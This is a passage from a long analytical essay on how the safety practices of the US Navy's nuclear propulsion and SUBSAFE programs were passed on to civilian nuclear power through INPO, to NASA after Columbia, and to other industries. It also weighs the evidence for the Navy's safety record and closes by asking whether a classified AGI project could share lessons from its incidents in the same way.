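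In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) declined to judge the accident because the facts were not all in and there might be lawsuits. He instead explained how he ran NR, which was then responsible for 153 reactors. He complained that people who asked about his success always hoped for a "simple, easy gimmick". An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering problems had once asked him for a copy of just one NR procedure, which was used to identify faulty equipment. The procedure did not solve the admiral's problem, and Rickover thought the admiral had never understood what the problem was.

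Rickover told the subcommittee that the parts of his program depended on each other, so nobody could leave out the hard ones. He wanted one person to be responsible for everything from research to repair, and managers who were engineers first. He also wanted designs with a large margin for the unexpected. For example, people had often pressed him to cut radiation shielding to make ships lighter. Removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would have made the ship only 2 percent lighter but raised the crew's radiation exposure tenfold.

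Taken literally, this advice was of little use to the civilian industry. Dozens of utilities owned the plants, several manufacturers designed them and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulated them, so no one could be responsible for everything.

Rickover said new operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. They spent six months in class, with about 700 hours of instruction and no multiple-choice questions in the exams, then 26 weeks at a working reactor on land. He refused to use simulators for this stage because the instructor just resets the switch after a mistake. He thought trainees would come to expect that their errors had no consequences.

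The industry trained its operators on simulators, a method Rickover had rejected. A utility cannot put a commercial reactor through one emergency after another for practice, so the NRC eventually required simulators that closely match each plant's control room. Operators now return to them regularly throughout their careers. The industry had adopted Rickover's aim of realistic, repeated practice for emergencies without adopting his method. So others can adopt parts of a program like NR's without the rest, at least if they understand what each part is for.

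The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, received a copy of the statement. In a short letter of thanks, Hendrie (1979) called it interesting and helpful, especially the part on operator training, but a polite letter is weak evidence that anything changed. The industry already had people who knew the Navy's methods. The four men running the Three Mile Island reactor when the accident began had all served in the nuclear Navy, but they were now working with a different kind of plant, under a company's procedures, and in a control room with dozens of unresolved alarms.

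### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The heads of the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards at every plant. They incorporated it in 1979, before the presidential commission on the accident published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The commentator Jack Devanney points out in *Why is INPO far more effective than...* that no law or executive order created INPO and that the plants pay for it. The directors who briefed the NRC included the chairman of Northeast Utilities and the president of Southern California Edison.

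Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation of why electricity companies would pay for inspectors to criticize them. After Three Mile Island, another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power in the United States, so every company had a stake in how the worst one behaved. Rees considers the resulting system a surprising success. He calls it communitarian regulation, in which the members of an industry agree on standards and hold each other to them.

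INPO's first president was Vice Admiral Eugene Wilkinson, who had been the first captain of *Nautilus* and later of USS *Long Beach*, the first nuclear-powered surface warship. He was reluctant to take the job, according to a review of his biography published by the American Nuclear Society. In a July 1980 letter to the NRC's safety advisers, Wilkinson (1980) reported that INPO could send out two evaluation teams. He wanted eight, enough to visit every operating plant each year, and a total staff of 200 by the end of 1980. His hardest immediate problem was finding experienced people to do the evaluations.

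Wilkinson's successor, Zack Pate, had commanded nuclear submarines and worked as a special assistant to Rickover. Pate later helped found a similar worldwide organization, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, according to the Naval Submarine League.

INPO settled on evaluating each plant about every two years. A team of INPO staff and experienced employees of other utilities spends a couple of weeks on site. They watch operators in the control room and on the simulator, follow maintenance crews on the job, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond what the law requires. If they see a mechanic skip a step in a procedure, they look for the same habit in other crews, ask whether supervisors have noticed it, and try to work out why managers have put up with it. At the end, they present their findings to the plant's managers and the head of the company.

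Like NR, INPO sends inspectors who know the work. Its visiting evaluators also take ideas back to their own plants, so one evaluation can improve two plants.

INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but it shares them with the heads of the other companies at an annual meeting, where an executive with a bad rating has to face his peers. The industry's insurance company also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership, though officially voluntary, is effectively required.

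INPO's other main job is spreading the lessons of incidents, so that operators at one plant don't repeat mistakes made at another. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be much worse at full power. That warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when they made the same mistake 18 months later.

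INPO therefore set up a network for such events in 1980. Plants report what went wrong, and INPO's analysts pick out the few reports that matter to other plants. They write these up with recommendations and send them to all members. On later visits, evaluators check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations. This check is essential because a plant can easily file a warning and forget it. NR follows up in much the same way but, unlike INPO, it can give orders.

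Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pate then took INPO's criticisms to the board of directors, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. INPO's system works best when backed by a regulator with powers INPO lacks, such as the power to close a plant.

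INPO and the NRC can also miss problems. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant during the several years the damage was growing.

### How much of the improvement was INPO's doing?

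American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the early 1980s. According to the NRC's 2007 *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, prepared under an international treaty, a typical plant in the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63 percent, meaning that it produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year. Its protection system also triggered six automatic scrams, or emergency shutdowns, a year. Federal energy statistics, which average the whole fleet, give a lower capacity factor of about 56 percent in 1980, rising to about 66 percent in 1990, 88 percent in 2000 and 92 percent in 2007.

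Scrams are a better measure of safety than capacity factor, which mainly shows that a plant is running well. A scram is a safe response to trouble, but it puts sudden demands on pumps, valves and operators, any of which might fail. If each scram carries the same small chance of leading to something worse, a plant that goes from six a year to one has removed five-sixths of that risk. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, argues that safety and performance go together because good maintenance prevents both accidents and lost production. This is often true, although a company could also raise its capacity factor for a while by putting off repairs.

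It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no group of plants without INPO for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also imposed new requirements for training, emergency procedures and control rooms, and expanded its program of inspectors stationed at the plants. Devanney, who greatly prefers INPO to the NRC, acknowledges that much of the rise in capacity factors in the 1980s came because demand for electricity caught up with an oversupply of power stations. Reliabilityweb attributes the industry's success to leadership, self-regulation, safety culture and first-line supervisors, and does not list growing demand or stricter government rules.

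INPO probably deserves a good part of the credit for the drop in scrams, which fell to fewer than two a year at a typical plant by the start of the 1990s. By then, INPO was counting scrams and comparing plants, and engineers were sharing the causes. INPO may also have helped raise capacity factors, but the case is weaker. Most of that gain came in the 1990s, when competition gave owners a stronger reason to shorten refueling shutdowns, companies with good records bought plants from weaker ones, and several poor performers closed.

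Still, INPO has worked on the same mission for more than 45 years, according to its *Learn About Us*, and its president in 2024 was another retired admiral, Robert Willard.

### NASA after *Columbia*

NASA accepted all the recommendations of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, including the independent technical authority. But it had hardly begun to plan that change when O'Keefe testified to the House Committee on Science on September 10, 2003. In a briefing paper included in *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report* (House Committee on Science, 2004), the committee's staff warned that NASA had a poor record of carrying out earlier recommendations, especially those not about hardware.

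NASA had already created one new organization that summer, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center at Langley Research Center in Virginia. Its engineers do their own tests and analyses of difficult technical problems and do not work for the programs they examine. NASA at first presented the center as a response to what the accident board wanted, but withdrew the claim after the board publicly disagreed. The center could tell a program manager that a part was dangerous, but it was not a technical authority. It did not control the requirement for that part, so the manager did not need its permission to fly. The center has outlasted the shuttle and still does this work, so it has probably been useful.

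NASA also promised to review more than 3,000 existing waivers by January 2004. The accident board had assumed that the new technical authority would do the review, but NASA assigned it to the shuttle program, which had granted the waivers. The board doubted that the program could review its own decisions critically.

A dispute that fall showed how a separate authority might have helped. Some NASA staff had objected to sending a new crew to the International Space Station, and senior managers had to step in. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had chaired the accident board, told Congress that the system had not dealt with the problem by itself. He did not want to depend on senior managers to catch such problems a year or 18 months later, when cost and schedule pressure had returned, according to SpaceRef.

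By 2005, NASA had an independent technical authority much like NAVSEA's. The agency's chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to individual engineers through documents called warrants. Each warrant holder was responsible for the requirements in one technical field or for one system. A program manager who wanted a waiver had to ask the warrant holder, who did not work for the program.

Michael Griffin, who replaced O'Keefe as administrator in April 2005, reorganized this system within about a year. He moved most of the authority from the warrant holders to the ordinary engineering organizations at NASA's centers, with separate lines of authority for safety and for crew health. A program manager still needs agreement from outside the program to depart from a technical requirement, and the two sides can take a dispute as far as the administrator.

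The redesign has advantages, since engineers at the centers know the hardware and a small group of warrant holders might have become another office for everyone else to work around. But the centers depend on the programs for much of their work, so their engineers have a reason to keep program managers happy. The accident board had criticized a similar dependence in the shuttle program's safety offices.

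### The task group and the next flight

O'Keefe had appointed 28 outsiders, led by the former astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether NASA was ready to fly again. This Return to Flight Task Group could only advise, whereas after the *Challenger* accident a team from the National Academy of Sciences could reject NASA's technical changes. That team turned down the first two designs for repairing the booster joint. The Academy offered to do something similar in 2003, but NASA apparently declined. O'Keefe did not want anyone outside NASA to sign off on a launch, because he thought this would make it less clear that NASA's own managers were responsible for safety. His argument resembled Rickover's view of responsibility, but at NR the person who took all the responsibility was an engineer who had spent decades on the technology.

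In June 2005, the task group concluded that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations that the accident board wanted completed before the next flight. The three failures were all technical. NASA had not stopped debris from coming off the fuel tank, had not toughened the shuttle enough to withstand it, and could not reliably repair the damage in orbit. The task group accepted NASA's plan for an independent technical authority, but this recommendation was easy to meet because the accident board had asked only for a detailed plan before the next launch. NASA soon replaced the arrangement it had planned.

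Seven members added a much harsher assessment. They thought NASA's leaders had let the launch schedule drive the work and had not insisted on enough engineering rigor. One of the seven, William Wegner, had been Rickover's deputy at NR. He knew the Navy's standards firsthand and told NASA it was falling short, but he had no power to stop the launch.

*Discovery* took off on July 26, 2005. About two minutes later, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off the fuel tank but missed the orbiter. The piece that destroyed *Columbia* had weighed about 1.6 pounds. The foam from *Discovery*'s tank came from a long foam ramp that NASA had considered removing before the flight but had decided was safe to leave in place. NASA grounded the shuttle again for almost a year and removed the ramp.

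The flight is evidence both for and against the reforms. NASA's engineers had again accepted a foam risk they did not fully understand. But this time new cameras showed them the foam coming off, the astronauts inspected the shuttle in orbit, and managers stopped flying until they had dealt with the problem. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, managers had treated lost foam as routine maintenance.

The shuttle flew 22 times after the *Columbia* accident without losing another crew, and NASA retired it in 2011. The shuttle may well have become safer, but 22 flights are too few to prove it. NASA had lost 2 shuttles in the first 113 flights, or about 1.8 percent. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (1 − 2/113)^22, or about two in three.

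### Why NASA's reforms may fade

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist whose book on *Challenger* NR used in its training, worked on the accident board's staff and saw a pattern in how NASA reacted to disasters. In *NASA Cultures*, she argues that the usual remedy after an accident is to repair the part that failed and replace or retrain the people involved, while the organization that led them to accept the risk stays much the same. NASA did more than this after *Challenger*. Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006) point out in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* that the changes were large enough to make people expect fewer accidents. But the budget and schedule pressures that had shaped NASA's decisions remained.

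Vaughan also points out that worried engineers wrote memos about the damaged seals before *Challenger*, but there was no similar written dissent about foam before *Columbia*. Engineers had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat tiles since before the first flight, so they treated it as something to repair between missions. A technical authority can rule only on the doubts that people bring to it, so it would have done little about foam unless someone had first reopened a question that everyone considered settled.

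The most recent reviews suggest that NASA still has trouble with technical authority. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, and it reports on NASA every year. Its *ASAP Annual Report for 2024* (2025) concentrates on leadership, risk management and safety culture, which had been the panel's main concerns for two years. The next report, released on February 25, 2026, named technical authority as one of several connected problems, along with the loss of staff, unstable budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). According to NASA, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed the criticism and agreed that the agency had to raise its standards in areas including how it structures oversight.

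In 2003, NASA owned the shuttle and could set its requirements in detail. It now often pays companies to carry its astronauts in spacecraft the companies own, which makes it less clear who is responsible for safety. Recent budget cuts are also set to reduce NASA's staff to the smallest number since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. A NASA engineer may still have the formal right to refuse a waiver, but the engineer also needs time to examine the company's design and enough knowledge of it to see what is wrong.

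### Other recipients, and NR's warning

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that advises the Department of Energy on safety at nuclear weapons sites, was better prepared than most to understand NR because several of its members and staff had worked there. On September 10, 2003, while O'Keefe was testifying in Congress, the board held a hearing with Thomas Beckett, NR's deputy director, and Storm Kauffman, who had signed NASA's second report on NR's behalf.

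Beckett began by warning the board that NR's lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience, and he left it to the board to decide what was useful. His warning was more modest than Rickover's 1979 claim that nobody could use parts of his program separately, but it came from the same experience. It also protected NR from blame if another organization copied it badly.

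Some of the practices the officials described might not transfer. Kauffman explained that NR's staff all wear civilian clothes, so a junior officer who is the expert on materials can argue with a captain who is not. Any organization could quickly adopt that practice. NR also hires most of its engineers straight from college so that it can teach them to be skeptical from the start, which an agency with thousands of experienced employees cannot do with its existing staff.

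The Department of Energy was considering looser contracts and changes to its own oversight at the time. Its *Meeting Summary* (2003) describes NR as a "Knowledgeable and Demanding Customer", meaning that NR's staff know enough to challenge its contractors. The same two pages list features of NASA that contributed to the *Columbia* accident, including fewer technical staff, more work for contractors and a weaker government ability to oversee them. NASA's safety panel raised very similar concerns in 2026.

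The hearing was part of a series that led the board to recommend in 2004 that the department strengthen its central technical control of nuclear safety. The department responded by appointing senior officials as central technical authorities. In this case, the board receiving the lessons had former NR people on its staff, and the law required the department to answer the board's recommendations publicly.

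The lessons reached the offshore oil industry indirectly. In April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a large oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated it recommended an independent safety institute modeled on INPO, and warned that the American Petroleum Institute was poorly suited to house one because it also lobbied for the industry. In 2011, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute anyway. Federal regulators later required offshore companies to have their safety programs audited by outside auditors that the center accredits. Oil companies had less reason than nuclear utilities to police each other, since one company's spill was unlikely to end offshore drilling permanently.

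Companies have also called in NR's former directors after accidents. Bowman served on a panel that examined safety at BP's American refineries after an explosion in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. The panel published a long, critical report in 2007. Three years later, *Deepwater Horizon* exploded while BP was leasing it. The panel had studied only refineries, so the explosion doesn't show that its advice was bad, but the lesson evidently did not spread far enough through the company. In January 2024, after a section of a Boeing 737's side blew out in flight, Boeing asked another former NR director, Admiral Kirkland Donald, to lead an independent review of its quality controls. Temporary advisers like these can bring excellent judgment, but the company's managers decide what to do after they leave.

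### Documents, people and institutions

The nuclear industry made more lasting use of the Navy's experience than NASA did, although it started with less written material. The industry had Rickover's statement, a general account of his principles, while NASA had two detailed reports, dozens of Navy documents and months of meetings with the people who used them. The quality of the documents therefore does not explain the difference.

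Documents are still valuable because they last and are easy to copy. Anyone can read Rickover's statement today, long after the people who heard it have retired. But a reader can accept a document's advice without changing anything, or copy one procedure and ignore what makes it work, as the admiral with the failing ships did.

Wilkinson adapted NR's practice of sending experts to watch the work for an industry where he could not give orders. Navy experience was not enough by itself. The operators at Three Mile Island had it too, and Wegner's did not keep *Discovery* on the ground. Unlike them, Wilkinson had an organization built to act on what he knew.

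An institution can keep asking about a weakness after the people who first noticed it have left. Todd La Porte, a political scientist who also contributed to *NASA Cultures*, emphasizes the role of outside "watchers" in keeping dangerous organizations reliable over decades. But survival is not enough if an institution cannot get its advice followed. NASA's safety panel is older than INPO and had been advising the agency for more than 30 years when *Columbia* was lost, but it can only publish its advice and hope that NASA or Congress acts on it. INPO's findings affect a plant's insurance and its executives' reputations, and the NRC can close a plant that ignores them.

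The comparison is not entirely fair to NASA. The utilities ran dozens of fairly similar reactors, so a fault at one was likely to matter at another, and they could measure their progress every year. NASA had one type of shuttle and flew it only a few times a year. It also had no peers, except perhaps in Russia, who could send experienced people to inspect it, so an INPO for crewed spacecraft would have had almost no members.

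The joint audits that the Navy and NASA were planning in 2003 might have filled part of this gap. If they had become routine, Navy engineers could have checked each year whether NASA was still keeping the promises it made after *Columbia*.

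## Who could check what the Navy programs said about themselves

Joint audits would have let NASA and the Navy check each other. Without them, NASA's account of NR rested mostly on what NR's staff told it. Some outside evidence did exist, because nuclear regulators had reviewed NR's reactor designs, congressional investigators had spent 14 months examining its laboratories and training reactors, and environmental inspectors had visited its sites.

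Praise from outsiders was not always independent evidence. On September 2, 2003, the chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, John Conway, wrote to Admiral Bowman that NR was a model program with several practices worth copying. His letter cited NR's annual reports and the two NASA reports, material that came largely from the Navy (Conway 2003). Treating the letter and the NASA reports as two endorsements would therefore count much of the same evidence twice. Some people at the board had worked at NR and knew more than the reports contained, but they were not detached observers.

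### Regulators who review but do not license

Unlike a utility, NR needs no license from the NRC to run a reactor, but it asks the NRC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, to review the design of each new class of reactor. NR gives them a safety analysis, much of it classified, that explains how the plant's systems work and how they would protect people in an accident. The NRC compares parts of the design with the latest commercial plants. According to NASA, these reviews are the only outside assessment of the safety of naval reactor plants.

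The advisory committee has a history of speaking plainly. In the 1950s it warned the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not enough information to be sure Fermi 1, an experimental power reactor planned for Michigan, would be safe at that site (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The commission allowed construction anyway, and in 1957 Congress required the committee to make its reports on civilian reactors public. Outsiders can therefore read the committee's reasoning about civilian plants, but not the classified analysis behind its opinions on naval reactors.

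The NRC's reviews have led to changes. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that the NRC had raised concerns about how much radiation one of NR's prototypes (training reactors on land) might release in an accident, and that NR had ordered modifications (GAO 1991). A prototype in Idaho did not strictly meet the civilian rule on where to put a reactor, because someone at the edge of the site could receive more than the permitted dose if 15 percent of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped. The NRC accepted the reactor because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate. That seems reasonable, but the NRC could only advise, and NR would have made the final decision even if the NRC had objected.

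The reviewers also look at designs rather than daily operations, so outsiders have to trust NR's own examiners on how crews run the plants. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no authority over NR. NR runs the program, regulates it and writes the reports on how well it has done. Its director told a Senate committee that NR's "regulatory oversight" protected the public and that its annual reports documented this (Houston, 2024).

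There are good arguments for the exemptions. An outside regulator would need many people with security clearances, and Rickover would have said that a second authority makes it harder to hold the first one responsible. NR also has strong reasons to avoid an accident, because one could close foreign ports to its ships. But only the director's superiors and Congress can overrule a director who makes a serious mistake or hides one, and they have to learn about it first.

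SUBSAFE has had less outside technical review than NR. No civilian regulator reviews submarine hulls and pipes the way the NRC reviews naval reactor designs, so NASA's visits in 2002 were unusual.

### Fourteen months with full access

GAO's investigation was the most thorough outside check of NR that the public can read about, and it began with complaints from inside the program. In August 1989, Representative Mike Synar asked GAO to look into allegations about the Knolls laboratory in New York and to find out whether NR was classifying documents to avoid embarrassment. An earlier report, GAO (1980), had examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the prototype in Windsor, Connecticut, including leaking radioactive valves and exposure to asbestos dust.

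The investigators worked from January 1990 to February 1991, and NR gave them full access to its information. They wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone with concerns to contact GAO's Albany office in the evening or on a weekend, so they did not depend on managers to choose their witnesses. A nuclear engineer on GAO's staff studied the design of every operating prototype. The team also took 57 air samples, made its own radiation measurements and checked the exposure records of 153 workers.

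GAO found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions, but it found some faults. In 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at a Knolls training site had worked in air containing more asbestos than federal limits allowed. Old waste dumps had polluted groundwater. At the Bettis laboratory, GAO found a radioactive spot on the floor, smaller than a dime, that violated the laboratory's own rule but no federal rule. GAO's April 1991 testimony to Congress, *Nuclear Health and Safety*, was similarly favorable.

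The team read over 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports from the prototypes, or about 14 percent. It read every report since the start of 1988, every report about certain safety systems or a possible risk to the environment, and every report since 1983 that NR had ranked as slightly more significant than the rest. This was a sensible way to look for a hidden accident, because a random sample of the same size would have missed any single report about six times out of seven. But the selection relied partly on NR's own ranking, and the team could not read about an incident that nobody had reported.

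None of the 12,000 reports came from a ship. The nine prototypes had run for a total of 247 reactor-years, a small part of the program's experience, and they seldom ran at full power during training. A prototype also has experienced instructors on hand and does not have to keep running in bad weather or combat. GAO's findings are good evidence about the prototypes and laboratories but weaker evidence about submarines, although NR trains the operators of both prototypes and submarines and sets their rules.

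GAO investigators went through thousands of classified documents and found 11 that they thought should not have been classified. NR's classifiers agreed about six and lowered the protection on two more. One of the 11 described a crane that had rolled 10 feet in high winds, and another a mild electric shock from a vending machine. Documents about asbestos and chemical spills, however, were unclassified. GAO concluded that NR was overcautious and was not hiding its problems, but that its secrecy had made the public suspicious.

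GAO had concluded in 1990 that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organization (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003), so its good opinion of NR carries some weight. But that opinion is now 35 years old, and a favorable review can go out of date quickly. In November 1996, NASA's safety panel decided that handing more shuttle work to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, another team found that cost cutting was weakening the shuttle program's ability to manage risk.

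### Environmental inspectors and medical researchers

Environmental agencies have power over parts of NR. Between January 1988 and June 1990, New York State inspected Knolls and its nearby training site 24 times, sometimes unannounced, and found nothing it had to report. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected the same sites seven times, sometimes with the state, and reported two deficiencies. In July 1990, Pennsylvania cited Bettis for groundwater pollution from its past waste disposal. Some of these agencies had only recently gained access to NR's sites when GAO wrote its report.

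Outsiders now do less of the harbor checking. The EPA used to survey the harbors in detail, and its results agreed with the Navy's. But its most recent reports, on New London, Connecticut, and Hampton Roads, Virginia, date from 2005, according to Mueller and colleagues. They add that the Navy encourages states to do their own monitoring and that the states' results also match the Navy's. Most of the regular audits that Mueller and colleagues describe are internal, done by shipyard auditors and NR representatives.

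Harbor samples can expose false Navy claims about pollution, but they don't show how close a crew has come to an accident. If an operator turns off the wrong pump and a colleague notices in time, there is no pollution in the water to detect.

University researchers have studied the health of the people who work near the reactors. Yale studied about 76,000 submariners in 1987, and in 2022 Johns Hopkins expanded an earlier study to more than 370,000 shipyard workers. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says none of the studies it lists linked cancer to radiation exposure, although its own dose report mentions another study that found a slight rise in leukemia. Researchers can find out independently who has died and of what, but they have to rely largely on Navy and shipyard records for the radiation doses.

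### What came out later

Four later disclosures complicate the Navy's account. One concerns old records about *Thresher*, and the other three concern people who broke the rules.

James Bryant, a retired Navy captain who had commanded a submarine of *Thresher*'s class, sued the Navy in 2019 for the records of its inquiry into the sinking. In February 2020, a federal judge ordered the Navy to start releasing them in monthly batches, and the first 300 pages came out that September, 57 years after the loss. The court of inquiry had found the facts in 1963, but the Navy published most of the evidence only after the judge's order.

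The papers confirmed the figures that Sullivan gave Congress in 2003 and added how the yard's managers had handled the bad test results. The new detail strengthens the lesson of SUBSAFE, because the program makes it much harder for a yard to keep such results to itself. It also shows what a summary can leave out, since a reader in 2003 could have learned that the joints were bad without learning how the organization had failed to act on them.

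The steel case is more damaging to SUBSAFE. Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls from 1985 to 2017. The false results covered at least 240 batches of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. Thomas later suggested that she had passed some of the batches because she thought it was stupid to test steel at −100 degrees Fahrenheit. She pleaded guilty in 2021. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million in a settlement.

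A colleague who was preparing to take over Thomas's job noticed the altered records. SUBSAFE's auditors had missed the fraud for about as long as their independent office had existed. Thomas's records were complete and signed, as SUBSAFE's rule on objective quality evidence requires, so an auditor who followed the paperwork from the submarine back to the foundry could have found everything in order. No hull is known to have failed because of the steel, probably in part because the Navy builds in a margin of safety, but the Navy had to spend money to make sure the submarines were still safe.

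This undermines the lesson NASA received in 2002, when the fraud had been going on for 17 years. Keeping evidence is still a good idea, but anyone who copies the practice should also send some samples to a different laboratory, because a second test could have caught Thomas's false results and a second signature on them would not have.

The cheating case concerns NR. In early 2014, the Navy announced that sailors at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on an exam they needed to pass to qualify as instructors. The Navy found out when someone offered the answers to a senior sailor, who reported the offer. It eventually implicated 78 sailors and decided to expel at least 34. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years.

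The sailor who spoke up did what NR says it expects of everyone. But many others had kept quiet, and NR's frequent inspections had missed the cheating for years. The case shows that records of passed exams are weak evidence that people know the material. NR also watches them handle drills on a working reactor, where competence is harder to fake. The case does not show that NR is wrong to rely on rigorous training and personal responsibility.

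The most recent case involves Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, which builds submarines and aircraft carriers. The public learned in September 2024 that the company had told the Navy and the Justice Department about welders who had not followed required procedures. The company said it had learned of the problem through internal reporting. That October, the Navy secretary told Congress that the suspect welds affected 26 ships, 3 in service and the rest under construction. He said the welds on the ships in service were not in places that affected safety or operations.

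This was a general failure of shipyard quality control. It concerns SUBSAFE only where a weld is inside the boundary that the program certifies, and NR only where a weld is part of the propulsion plant. The yard caught the fault and reported it, as it should, but three of the ships had already gone into service. The Navy's statement about safety came early, and from the organization that had accepted the ships.

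People inside the organizations discovered the false steel tests, the cheating and the bad welds, rather than an outside regulator or a routine Navy audit. An organization that copies the Navy's audits should therefore take equal care to protect employees who report a colleague. Outside scrutiny, through Bryant's lawsuit, the criminal case against Thomas and questions from Congress, helped make the facts public. Without it, the Navy could have kept more of the details to itself.

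### Whether the practices work, and whether they explain the record

The Navy's account supports two easily confused claims: that its practices do what they are supposed to do, and that those practices caused its good safety record.

A recipient can test the first claim without access to Navy secrets. Suppose a factory wants to try SUBSAFE's method of following one critical part through all its records. The managers could hide 20 errors among the records for 1,000 harmless practice parts, then have one team use the factory's usual checklist and another use the Navy's method. If the first team finds 8 errors and the second finds 15, the Navy's method is probably better at finding errors in that factory. The result would stand even if the Navy had exaggerated its own success. A hospital could also adopt NR's rule that someone must check later whether a correction worked, and count how many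 problems come back.

These tests work because small errors are common and the results come quickly. They cannot show that a practice prevents disasters, which are too rare for a factory or hospital to count. Some of NR's practices may also work only together. Written dissent, for example, does little good if the director ignores it.

The second claim is much harder to establish, even if NR's record is accurate. NR reports no reactor accidents in more than 7,600 reactor-years. If the true rate were one accident in every 2,500 reactor-years, NR would have expected about three by now, and the chance of none would be about 5 percent (e⁻³). So the record is good evidence that the true rate is lower than that, but not that it is close to zero. With 97 reactors running, a rate of one in 2,500 reactor-years would mean an accident about every 26 years.

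American civilian power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years and had one large accident, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, NR would have expected about 1.5 accidents and had about a one in five chance of having none. Fermi 1, a small experimental plant in Michigan, also had a partial meltdown in 1966. Including it doubles the civilian rate and cuts NR's chance to about one in twenty. NR has probably done better than the civilian industry, but there have been so few accidents that counting Fermi 1 makes a large difference to the comparison.

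NR's reactors also differ from civilian ones in ways that have little to do with its letters or audits. They are small, fairly simple and naturally stable. GAO noted that the seven prototypes then operating had less combined power than one typical commercial reactor. NASA noted that NR's reactors also give operators more time to respond than the shuttle did. NR deserves the credit for these designs, but NASA could not have given the shuttle's operators more time by copying NR's meetings.

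Design is not the whole explanation either. The Soviet navy also used small reactors and had several serious accidents, including a loss of cooling on the submarine K-19 in 1961 and an explosion during the refueling of K-431 in 1985. Small size alone therefore does not make a naval reactor safe. But Soviet designs, shipyards and training all differed from NR's, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

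NR's unbroken record fits two theories of accidents that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board consulted, though each would explain it differently. High reliability theory holds that a well-run organization can make up for human mistakes, so its supporters would credit NR's training and discipline. Normal accident theory holds that complicated organizations and technology must eventually fail. Its supporters could say that NR's reactors are simple and slow enough to avoid the worst of this problem, or that NR has been lucky so far.

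NR's strict training, long-serving directors, written dissents, cautious designs and generous staffing have existed together for most of its history, so researchers cannot separate their effects by studying NR alone. They would need to compare many organizations that use different combinations of these practices, including some that have had accidents.

NR could provide better evidence from its own files, which hold decades of incident reports and examination results from dozens of ships. Researchers with clearances could check whether crews that report more small faults go on to have fewer serious ones. They would have to account for NR's habit of lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident, and for the possibility that good captains both report more and run safer ships.

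SUBSAFE's lapse in the 1980s is the closest thing to an experiment in the public record. Faults appeared as people grew careless about the rules, which suggests the practices improve the quality of the work. But no certified submarine sank during that period, so the lapse doesn't show how many sinkings the practices have prevented.

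## Whether the model carries over to a classified AGI project

Nobody can say how many accidents the Navy's practices have prevented, but the Navy has shown that a secret program can describe such practices in public. It is tempting to conclude that a classified AGI project could do the same with the lessons of its own incidents. That conclusion depends on five premises:

- the project can state many of these lessons without revealing how it built its systems
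- stating them does not help a rival build a stronger system
- outsiders face hazards similar enough to use the lessons
- the project has a reason to share them
- the recipients can act in time

Sharing does little good unless all five premises hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises may hold for one lesson and fail for another. A report that staff ignored an alarm would hardly help a rival, whereas a report on a better training method might help it a great deal. Asking which lessons a project could share is therefore more useful than asking whether it could share them all.

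### Describing an incident without describing the system

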